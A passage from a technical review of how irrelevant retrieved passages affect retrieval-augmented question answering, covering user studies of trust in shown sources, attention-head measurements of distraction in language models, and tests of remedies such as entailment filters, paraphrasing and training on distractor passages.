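- a random mix, with the needed paragraph for some questions and an on-topic but unhelpful one for others
- the needed paragraph, with the important sentences highlighted in both texts

For one question, the system had to name the platform that the journalist Prakhar Gupta wrote for and that closed after the death of Rajaji, an Indian statesman. It wrongly answered *South Asian Voices*. The useful background was an article on the magazine *Swarajya*, which mentions that the magazine closed after Rajaji's death, and the unhelpful background was a biography of Rajaji.

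Each person judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The table leaves out the group with highlights.

| Background | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 89% | 61% | 73% |
| **Useful** | 88% | 47% | 77% |
| **Useful, in the mixed group** | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| **Unhelpful, in the mixed group** | 74% | 60% | 65% |

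People given unhelpful background judged the system's answers correctly 65% of the time. They would have scored 70% by agreeing with every answer, and the instructions had told them that the system was right 70% of the time.

An appendix to the paper compares this 65% with 78% for people who saw no background, but the 78% is probably a mistake. The main results give 73% for that group, and its agreement rates imply about the same (0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 39% = 74%). The confidence ratings listed with the 78% also match those of the group with useful background. The loss from unhelpful background is therefore probably about 8 points instead of 13, which is only about 1.8 times its standard error and so suggestive at best. The evidence is stronger for the difference within the mixed group, between 78% with useful background and 65% with unhelpful background (p = 0.01).

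Almost all of the loss came from people rejecting right answers. They accepted 74% of right answers when given unhelpful background and 89% when given none, but accepted wrong answers about equally often (60% and 61%). People may have taken the lack of support in the second paragraph as a sign that the answer was wrong. They were also less confident in these judgments, which should limit the damage if they go on to look for better evidence.

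The system's answer stayed the same and only the person's opinion of it differed, so this is not a corruption. Irrelevant passages could still do harm in addition to corruptions, because even when a model keeps its right answer, the passage might lead the user to reject it.

### Showing sources as a safeguard

Many systems show their sources so that users can catch errors. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, useful background cut people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. This gives the practice some support, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers with the necessary facts in front of them. Highlighting the important sentences didn't help, and useful background seemed to make people more confident in their mistaken judgments.

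These participants had the background on the screen and were required to judge each answer, whereas ordinary users have to decide whether to look at the sources at all. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they were already suspicious. *Trust Me on This* (2026) similarly found that users' trust in retrieval-based answers didn't always match the quality of the answers.

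Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 5,151 people, varying whether a chatbot displayed sources or its confidence (*When Should I Trust This?*). Both had small effects on how people rated an answer, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The paper also cites earlier work in which people often didn't open source links.

An irrelevant source can thus make an answer look better to someone who doesn't read the source, and may make a right answer look worse to someone who does. Showing fewer sources would help only if the system could pick the useful ones, and the classifiers that Oh and Thorne trained could not reliably recognise harmful passages. Showing only passages that agree with the answer would be worse, because it would hide passages like the article on *Swarajya*, which was useful because it contradicted the system's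 answer.

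## What measurements inside language models show

Counting changed answers shows how often irrelevant text does harm, but doesn't explain how a sentence that suggests no other answer can make the correct one less likely. To study this, researchers record the numbers a language model computes while answering, then change some of them and check whether that restores the correct answer.

### Logits, attention heads and the residual stream

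To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit of s) over all tokens s

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 2 doesn't change them. If the right token's logit is 3 higher than that of the next most likely token, the right token is about 20 times as likely. If it is 2 higher, the right token is about 7 times as likely.

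The models in this section are transformers, which process their input in a series of layers. They keep a long vector for each position in the input, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it:

- An attention head brings in information from other positions. It gives each position a weight, with all the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there.
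- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and adds information associated with what is already there.

The sum of the contributions at the last position determines the logits for the next token, so researchers can estimate how much each head raised or lowered a particular logit. They can also switch a head off by replacing its contribution with zero.

### Words in the context become more likely outputs

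Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked language models simple factual questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside. In front of each question they put a true statement of the same kind (bananas are white on the inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word ("Promotion"). They then tracked the right answer and the word that the added text had introduced, here "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion". These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, before and after adding the text:

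| Added text | Logit of the right answer | Its probability | Logit of the added word | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of fact** | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% |
| **Unrelated fact** | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.01% → 0.25% |
| **Random word** | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

Adding a word to the prompt made the model more likely to produce that word in every case, even when the word was random. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment, and they found it in all five models they tested. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

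Adding an unrelated fact to the prompt made a word from that fact about 30 times as likely to be the next token, but its probability was still only 0.25%. The probability of the right answer fell by three percentage points on average, though it rose for some kinds of question. On questions about national languages, it rose from an average of 23% to 56%, probably because the unrelated fact signaled that the model should complete a factual statement. Without such a fact, Llama favored "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of".

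Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch and trained the switches to favor the right answer over the added word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this picked out 36 heads. The added text had cut the right answer's lead over the added word from 10.76 logits to 7.69, and switching off the 36 heads raised it to 13.20. Switching them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than three points. But the right answer had ranked first with or without the added text, so these heads had not been causing wrong answers on the test questions.

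The figure of 36 also makes the list of heads seem more definite than it is, because several different sets of heads can evidently have the same effect. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for capital cities, it returned between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads.

Earlier work found different attention heads for different kinds of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026). They searched for a set of 80 heads for each of 19 kinds of fact, and for one more set using a mixture of them. The set from the mixture worked about as well as the specialized sets and did less damage to the model's recall of other facts. Of its 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one specialized set.

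### When the answer itself changes

A shift in logits matters to a user only if it changes the output. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) had models write answers to questions that followed a true sentence about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. They compared base models, trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests.

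| Model | Base, question alone | Base, with the sentence | Tuned, question alone | Tuned, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 57.0% | 7.6% | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 79.4% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 67.4% | 54.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% |

The base models lost 32 points on average, and the tuned ones lost about 4. Some of the larger losses may have occurred because models gave answers in an unusable form, as in the gold-passage experiments that Mazuryk and colleagues reran. Either way, results from base models probably overstate the danger to users of ordinary assistants.

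Copying seems to explain only part of the loss in accuracy. Liu and Chu measured how much more likely a model became to repeat the added sentence, and found sets of attention heads that controlled this tendency. Switching off a set tailored to each kind of fact almost eliminated the tendency, but average accuracy across the six models with the added sentence rose only from 60.7% to 62.1%. It had been 77.5% without the sentence. Switching off the tailored sets also lowered accuracy on the question alone by 6.8 points, which is too little to account for the remaining gap. Switching off a more general set, containing 2% to 4% of all heads, halved the copying and raised accuracy to 64.5%.

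A model can also give a wrong answer that the irrelevant text doesn't contain. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a sentence about the Honda Civic before a question about the original language of the film *A Secret*, and Llama 3 changed its answer from French to Japanese. This is an unsupported change, as defined earlier for lost answers, because the sentence doesn't mention Japanese. Irrelevant sentences changed 38.3% of Llama 3's answers, although accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%.

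Cheng and colleagues examined 500 candidate answers that an irrelevant sentence had moved into a model's top three. Of these, 71% combined something from the sentence (Honda is Japanese) with the type of answer the question called for (a language), giving "Japanese". Their measurements suggest that two groups of components compete, one working from the question and the other bringing in the added text. Switching off important attention heads in the second group could change the answer from "Japanese" back to "French".

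*Better and Worse with Scale* compares models of one older family with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models resisted false statements better but copied random words more strongly. A false statement raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while a random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest.

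### How a sentence about computers weakens "Berlin"

When Kukreja and colleagues put various texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", the logit of "Berlin" changed as follows:

| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| **"Germany's capital city is Berlin."** | +4.8 |
| **"The capital of France is Paris."** | +1.8 |
| **"Computers are useful."** | −1.1 |
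| **"Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently."** | −2.3 |
| **"The capital of Germany is Munich."** | −2.6 |

The sentence about France presumably raises "Paris" as well as "Berlin", so its +1.8 doesn't mean that it makes "Berlin" a safer answer. Niu and colleagues found that a fact of the same kind raised the right answer by 0.75 logits on average, but raised the added word by 4.08. Zheng and Shi directly measured the change in the right answer's lead over the added word. In the three-quarters of their test cases where such a fact did appreciable harm, it cut that lead by 3.86 logits on average.

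When the added sentence is about computers, entrainment makes "Computers" more likely, which leaves less probability for "Berlin", but it doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" falls. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the reason by tracing the effect from the added sentence to the answer in five open base models with up to eight billion parameters.

The first test was whether an irrelevant sentence disrupts what the model knows about Germany. MLPs add information associated with the country at the position of "Germany", and this signal stayed effectively the same when the irrelevant sentence came first. MLPs added associated information at the irrelevant word "Computers" in the same way, so the model processes it much as it does the relevant word.

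Next, some attention heads copy words from the sentence to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. To confirm this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word while holding the attention weights fixed. The heads' output changed to match the new word. Some of this copying happens even when the text has no repeated pattern to prompt it, and one head can copy several words at once.

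Other heads, in the middle layers, are more selective. They gave 19% to 27% of their attention to the right answer when the text stated it, and only about 1% to unrelated filler. The loss of support for "Berlin" can therefore occur without these heads attending to "Computers" as they would to an answer.

To test whether the damage from an irrelevant sentence passes through the middle layers, the researchers replaced the last-position outputs of all attention heads in those layers with the outputs from a run without the sentence. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. But when the added sentence stated the right answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the sentence's benefit, so it was too broad to separate harmful text from useful text.

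### The intrusion score

Kukreja and colleagues therefore ranked individual heads by an intrusion score. For each head h, let a be the share of its attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, and let C be its direct contribution to the logit of the right answer:

intrusion score(h) = average of a × max(0, C without the text − C with the text)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the sentence about computers and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, its score for this question is the attention share times the drop, or 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A head scores zero if it gives no attention to the sentence or if its contribution to "Berlin" rises.

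By design, the score picks out heads whose support for the right answer falls. The more informative result concerns the source of that fall. Each head's contribution is a sum over positions, so it can be split into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else, mainly the question. For 20 high-scoring heads in each model, chosen to exclude those most important for using helpful text, a short irrelevant sentence had these average effects:

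| Model | Change in support for the right answer | Part from the irrelevant text | Part from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| **Mistral 7B** | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| **Pythia 6.9B** | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| **GPT-2 XL** | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

So "Computers" hardly pushes against "Berlin" directly. The heads contribute less from the question itself, even though the information about Germany is still there.

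In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, this may happen because the sentence drew some attention away from the words in the question that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention the sentence drew came from a marker at the start of the input, so the weaker contributions there probably have another cause, such as a change in the information available to these heads at the last position.

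This account is incomplete, especially for Llama. The 20 heads' direct support for the right answer fell by only 0.06, while the answer's logit fell by 1.45. In a separate test, replacing the outputs of Llama's 20 highest-scoring heads with those from an undistracted run restored about 24% of the lost logit, so most of the loss must involve other components. Much of the fall in support also occurred with neutral filler of the same length, so some of it seems to come from extra text, whatever it contains.

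The intrusion heads differ from the entrainment heads. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published for capital cities. Two random sets of those sizes would share 0.7 heads on average, so the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

### From a lower logit to a wrong answer

A lower logit changes the answer only if a rival overtakes it, and irrelevant text often lowers the rivals too. Kukreja and colleagues report average changes both in the right answer's logit and in its lead over the strongest rival:

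| Model | Logit, short sentence | Lead, short sentence | Logit, long paragraph | Lead, long paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| **Mistral 7B** | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| **Pythia 6.9B** | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| **GPT-2 XL** | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, adding a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 but reduced its lead over the rival answer by only 0.28. That reduction in the lead makes the right answer about a quarter less likely relative to its rival, and changes the model's answer only if the two were already close. In Qwen, short sentences strengthened the right answer on average. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead more in every model, but still not enough to overturn an answer the model strongly favors.

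### Reversing the damage

Kukreja and colleagues tried two ways of reversing the damage on four tasks. Two of the tasks, GSM-DC and GSM-IC, are arithmetic word problems with irrelevant details. The other two mix useful text with distractors. HotpotQA adds distractor paragraphs to the two that contain the evidence, and PubMedQA adds distractor abstracts to the one that the biomedical question is about.

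The first method masks attention from the last position to the context in about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and left out heads that matter for retrieving useful evidence.

The second is a patch. Each time the model generates a token, the patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last position in a late layer with the one from a run without distractors.

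Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that a method restores. For example, Llama answered 68% of HotpotQA questions correctly with only the useful paragraphs and 18% with eight more added. The mask raised this to 47%, recovering 29 of the 50 lost points, or 58%. These are the averages across models and numbers of distractors:

| Task | Mask, about 10 heads | Mask, 20 heads | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
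| **GSM-DC** | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| **GSM-IC** | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| **HotpotQA** | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| **PubMedQA** | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| **Average** | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The 20-head mask recovered less, probably because it included heads that also bring in useful evidence.

The patch isn't a practical remedy because it needs a run of the same question without the distractors, and anyone who could identify and remove the distractors could use the answer from that run. In Llama, the patch comes at layer 30 of 32, when the model has done nearly all of its computation. The patch therefore copies in something close to the undistracted run's finished answer, so the 97.6% recovery is expected and gives little indication of where the damage began.

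The mask doesn't require a clean run, so its four-task average of 57% is the more useful result. However, an appendix that compares all the methods under the same conditions gives 45.3% for PubMedQA instead of 63.3%, which would lower that average to about 52%. The mask's effect also varies erratically. On HotpotQA, it didn't improve Llama's accuracy with four added paragraphs, but raised it from 22% to 56% with six. On PubMedQA, one extra abstract had slightly helped Pythia, and the mask then lowered Pythia's accuracy from 66% to 57%.

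It is also unclear why the mask works. On the simple factual questions used to find the heads, a ten-head mask raised the logit of Llama's right answer by only 0.009 after a short irrelevant sentence, far less than the drop of 1.45. The large gains on the four tasks may therefore have another cause, perhaps because the distractors in those tasks are longer and closer to the topic.

Using the mask would require access to the model's internal attention. Someone would also have to specify which parts of the input to block, because the mask does not distinguish useful text from irrelevant text. When Kukreja and colleagues supplied both kinds of text together and blocked both in a set of 20 intrusion heads, the right answer became less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Training and filtering, the more common remedies, are meant to make that distinction.

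The four-task results come from open base models of about seven billion parameters, so they may not carry over to much larger models or to commercial assistants. They are even less likely to apply to the 2017 reader, a recurrent network with no attention heads of this kind and no residual stream. In that reader, the abstracts changed the question's word vectors, whereas in the newer models the information about the question's subject largely survives.

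### Why random passages can still be nearly harmless

These measurements seem to conflict with the pilot by Oh and Thorne, in which random passages beside a gold passage changed at most 2% of right answers. The gold passage probably explains much of the difference. In the Berlin example, a sentence stating the answer raised its logit by 4.8, while the sentences about computers lowered it by 1.1 and 2.3. The effects of several texts may not simply add up, but when a passage raises the answer's logit that much, irrelevant text has to lower it further before the answer changes.

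*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* reports results for larger, instruction-tuned models. Of the TriviaQA questions these models had answered correctly without documents, the table shows how many they still answered correctly when given different documents.

| Documents supplied | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 17B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One relevant** | 90.4% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
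| **One relevant, three random** | 87.7% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| **One relevant, three distracting** | 82.6% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| **One random** | 1.7% | 38.8% | 33.9% |

Adding random documents to a relevant one barely harmed the models' answers, but giving the models only a random document eliminated most of their right answers. Inside the models, adding random documents to a relevant one left the vector at the last position close to where it was with the relevant document alone. A random document by itself moved that vector far from where it was with no document, and larger movements tended to accompany refusals.

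The instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the time when it had only a random document. Its base version, given the same kind of document, declined 3.8% of the time and answered 89.4% of these questions correctly. The instruction-tuned model therefore lost accuracy mostly through refusals, which instruction tuning had made much more common. The random document had not erased the information needed to answer.

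Other differences in setup could also matter. The pilot used FiD, a reader in which a random passage can't alter the encoding of the gold passage. FiD had also been trained on search results, unlike the base models that Kukreja and colleagues used. For each question, their default procedure picks the most damaging sentence from a pool rather than a random one. The pilot counted only changed answers, so it missed any loss of support too small to change the output.

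A gold passage does not fully prevent irrelevant text from causing errors. Llama's score on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18% with eight paragraphs added to the two useful ones. The added paragraphs were ordinary encyclopedia text, some of it possibly close to the topic, and the model had not learned to answer from such a mixture. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one model the same questions with and without a gold passage, add the same random text in both cases, and record both the right answer's lead and the answer the model writes.

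## Tests of remedies and what they cost

A remedy can protect right answers and still make a system less accurate, because the text it blocks might also have corrected wrong ones. A test therefore needs to count both the errors a remedy prevents and the corrections it loses.

The 25 changes that Weissenborn and colleagues inspected show how the two combine. Suppose a filter had kept the first answer in eight of the 11 corruptions and three of the 14 corrections:

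| | Corrections | Corruptions | Net gain over the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| **Filter that blocks 8 corruptions and 3 corrections** | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| **Filter that blocks everything** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter adds five right answers, while blocking everything loses the three that the second pass had gained. The eight and the three are the changes for which the inspectors found no obvious information in the abstracts, so a gain of five is roughly what perfect detection of uninformative abstracts could have achieved. A real filter would probably do worse because, unlike the inspectors, it could not compare each abstract with the right answer.

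The more retrieved text helps, the more selective a filter has to be. The Llama model in *Return or Revise?* made roughly three to four times as many corrections as corruptions, so a filter for it would have to block corruptions at three to four times the rate at which it blocked corrections just to keep the number of correct answers the same.

Few studies count both the harm a remedy prevents and the benefit it gives up. Many report only accuracy, but some of these measure it separately with text that can hardly help, such as random passages, and with text that usually helps. The first result suggests how much harm the remedy prevents, and the second suggests how much benefit it gives up.

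### Checking whether a passage supports the answer

Yoran and colleagues built a filter for readers that developers can't retrain. It works in three steps:

1. Llama-2-13B answers the question twice, once without text and once with a retrieved passage.
2. A much smaller network, trained on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, estimates the probability that the passage entails the second answer.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system returns the second answer. Otherwise it returns the first.

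The test sets included 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts to answer, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. Scores are F1 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle and EM for the other sets.

| Questions | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random, filtered |
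|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| **2WikiMultiHopQA** | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| **Bamboogle** | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| **StrategyQA** | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

With random passages, the entailment filter restored every score to its level without retrieved text. An entailment check suits this case well because a passage can't entail an answer unrelated to it. When Yoran and colleagues examined errors on Natural Questions that followed a random passage, the passage contained the wrong answer only 37% of the time. In the other errors, the model changed its answer without support from the passage.

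When the search found useful passages, the filter removed much of their benefit. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the top search result raised the score by 24 points, and filtering took away 16 of them. Yoran and colleagues looked at 25 cases per dataset where the passage had led to a right answer but the filter gave a low probability that the passage entailed it. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the model answered correctly although the passage didn't directly entail the answer, partly because the model can combine retrieved facts with its own knowledge.

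Questions with several steps suffer most because the system answers each step and the filter has to accept every answer. If the filter accepted 80% of sound steps and its mistakes were independent, it would accept only about half of sound three-step answers (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The filter also does not protect against misleading text. It would let through "Vienna stands on the Elbe", for example, because that sentence entails the answer "the Elbe".

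### Rewriting the passage around the question

A system can also remove the irrelevant parts of a passage and keep the rest. In *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave a language model the question and had it paraphrase each gold passage, then compared a reader model's answers from the original and from the paraphrase. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each served as paraphraser and as reader, which gave four combinations per dataset.

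Paraphrasing raised scores by an average of 4.8 points on HotpotQA and 8.0 on StrategyQA. On Natural Questions it helped in three of the four combinations. On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 points. The gold text there consisted of short, hand-picked facts with little to remove. The paraphrasing model's input also included the wrong options, and it sometimes added distracting text about them.

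Some of the gains come from inferences the paraphrasing model adds, rather than from removing irrelevant material. One question is whether Bruce Lee was absent from the University of Washington's 1964 graduation ceremony. The original text mentions that Lee dropped out early that year, and the paraphrase adds that he "probably did not attend". The reader model then only had to repeat that answer.

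Lee and colleagues tested paraphrasing only on gold passages, so their results don't show how many corruptions it would prevent after a real search. If a passage contains no evidence, a model told to paraphrase it for the question might add an answer of its own, which could be wrong.

### Training readers on irrelevant passages

Unlike filtering and paraphrasing, training can change how the reader treats retrieved text. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt requires no training, but it backfired when Yoran and colleagues tried it. Given a random passage, Llama-2-13B scored 17.2 on Natural Questions when each example included a top search result, compared with 28.2 when the examples had no passages. The model apparently learned from the examples with passages to rely on whatever text it was given.

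Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model, training it further on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of two other sets. Each training example paired a question, or one step of a question, with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability. The model had to produce the correct output whichever passage it was given, so relying on the passage helped only some of the time. Each training run took a few hours on one graphics processor.

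To separate the effect of the mixture from that of training in general, they also trained one version without passages and another with top results only:

| Passages in training | Natural Questions, top result | Natural Questions, random | 2WikiMultiHopQA, top result | 2WikiMultiHopQA, random | StrategyQA, top result | StrategyQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42.8 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
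| **Top results only** | 46.3 | 31.4 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| **Mixed** | 45.7 | 33.8 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

When the passage was random, the version trained on the mixture scored 2.4 to 4.1 points higher than the version trained only on top results. It also scored within a point of the version trained and tested without passages. When the passage was the top result, training on the mixture lowered the score by 0.6 points on Natural Questions, which is within the variation between training runs, and did not lower it on the other two sets. This balance of gains and losses is much better than the entailment filter's.

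The benefit transferred less well to new kinds of questions. Yoran and colleagues trained a version on 2WikiMultiHopQA and StrategyQA and tested it on Bamboogle. It scored higher than the untrained model with random passages (43.6 versus 39.5) but lower with top results (64.7 versus 68.0). Bamboogle provided only 120 test questions, so neither difference is reliable.

### Training on hard distractors

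Amiraz and colleagues trained reader models on harder passages. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and paired each with five passages. In the "hard" version, half the questions had one relevant passage and four chosen for their high distracting effect (a model's tendency to answer from a passage that lacks the answer). The other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. Two comparison versions used the top five search results, one with a reranker and one without.

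The paper's headline gain is up to 7.5% in accuracy. It corresponds to the smaller of two models, Llama 3.2 3B, on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where hard training scored 49.7% and the better comparison version 42.1%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the trade-off more clearly. Each cell gives accuracy after training on reranked search results, then after hard training:

| Test questions | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | Overall |
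|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | 19.9% → 32.0% | 63.2% → 59.8% | 47.0% → 49.4% |
| **PopQA** | 18.0% → 21.6% | 75.1% → 71.2% | 51.2% → 50.4% |
| **TriviaQA** | 58.4% → 68.9% | 87.5% → 87.0% | 79.4% → 82.0% |
| **WebQuestions** | 30.4% → 36.8% | 59.6% → 59.7% | 48.6% → 51.0% |

The training questions all came from Natural Questions, so the gains on TriviaQA and WebQuestions are evidence that the benefit transfers to other datasets. Most of the improvement came when no passage was relevant. When a passage was relevant, hard training lowered accuracy by more than three points on Natural Questions and PopQA.

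Whether hard training raises overall accuracy depends on how often the search fails. On Natural Questions, it raised accuracy by 12.1 points when there was no relevant passage and lowered it by 3.4 when there was one, so it helps overall if more than about 22% of searches find nothing relevant. On PopQA, the gain was 3.6 points and the loss was 3.9, so the threshold is about 52%. Relevant passages were missing for roughly 40% of the test questions in both sets, so overall accuracy rose on Natural Questions and fell slightly on PopQA.

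The scores also don't separate wrong answers from refusals. Hard training rewards a correct answer even when all five passages are useless, which may teach the model to answer from memory when it would otherwise have declined. That would produce more right answers, but it could also produce more wrong ones.

### Answering from memory first

When a model can already answer a question correctly, giving it no retrieved text may be safest. In *Can Open-Domain QA Reader Utilize External Knowledge Efficiently like Humans?*, Varshney, Luo and Baral (2022) tested a system that first answers closed-book and uses retrieved passages only if its confidence is below a set threshold. Confidence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a confidence of 0.68. If confidence is too low, FiD, the reader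 from the pilot by Oh and Thorne, answers from a few passages. If FiD's confidence is also too low, it tries again with more passages, up to 100.

On Natural Questions, the system scored up to 55.10% exact match, while FiD scored 54.43% when it always read 100 passages. On TriviaQA, the scores were 72.33% and 72.07%. The savings in computation were much larger than these gains in accuracy. A smaller version of the system matched the accuracy of the corresponding FiD with 18% of the computation.

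Varshney and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to less distraction, but it could also have come from combining two models that could each answer questions the other missed. The gain was much larger, from 32.88% to 40.17%, when a smaller FiD received only one passage. A single passage often lacked the evidence FiD needed, so the closed-book model would have helped even if the passage had caused no distraction.

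The system also fails when the closed-book model is confident but wrong, because it doesn't read the passage that would have corrected the answer. This is a particular risk for facts that have changed since training.

### Predicting whether a passage will help

A separate predictor can look at the passages before the system decides. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small network to score how useful a passage is to a particular reader. Its input is the question and one passage. To create training labels, they had the reader answer from each passage alone and computed

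utility = (a + e) / 2

where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and e is the degree to which the passage entails the answer, from 0 to 1. One question asks who sings a certain duet with the country singer Reba McEntire. A passage about the song led the reader to the right answer, Linda Davis. A passage about an album of McEntire's other duets led it to Trisha Yearwood, so that passage should get a low score.

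The label can be nearly the same for very different passages. If the reader answers correctly from memory despite an irrelevant passage, a is 1 and e is near 0, so the utility is about 0.5. If a false passage leads it to a wrong answer, a is 0 and e is near 1, which also gives about 0.5. A second part of the training, which predicts only whether the answer was right, should partly separate the two cases.

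The predictor scores each passage a reader receives, and the highest score serves as the estimate of how reliable the reader's answer is. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the predictor rated the right one higher 70% to 86% of the time, depending on the reader and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But adding a distracting passage can never lower the highest score, so the estimate is better suited to detecting missing evidence than distraction.

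The estimate can help a system decide when not to answer. Gemma 2 27B answered 65% of questions correctly on average, and 74% when it answered only the 80% of questions with the best scores. Out of 100 questions, it would have withheld about 14 wrong answers and 6 right ones. That may be worthwhile where a wrong answer is worse than none, but the system still doesn't answer those 14 questions correctly.

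Dado and colleagues predicted the effect of retrieval more directly. They defined the gain from retrieval as

gain = log (quality of the answer with passages / quality without)

If the quality is 0.8 with passages and 0.4 without, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. A negative gain means that the passages made the answer worse. The system uses the passages when the predicted gain is positive. Dado and colleagues compared several kinds of predictor, measuring the correlation between predicted and actual gains (1 would be perfect and 0 useless):

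| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| **The question and word statistics from the collection** | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| **The question and passages, read by a trained network** | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| **The reader's internal state before it answers** | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| **The question, passages and both finished answers** | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The question alone is therefore almost useless for predicting whether retrieval will help. The last predictor is the most accurate, but it requires the reader model to generate two complete answers for every question. The predictor based on the internal state avoids 82% to 95% of that generation, but it still needs the search results and access to the model's internals.

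To measure the effect on answers, Dado and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their quality from 0 to 1. These are the results for Falcon 3 10B with BM25 searches, where the third column uses the best version of the predictor based on the internal state:

| Questions | Never use passages | Always use them | Follow the prediction | Always choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
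| **HotpotQA** | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

Following the prediction achieved about 30% of the possible improvement on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but only 8% on HotpotQA. The benefit generally shrank with a stronger retriever, and on HotpotQA some versions of the predictor did slightly worse than always using the passages. As in the worked example, better search results corrupt fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones, so there is less to gain from ignoring the passages.

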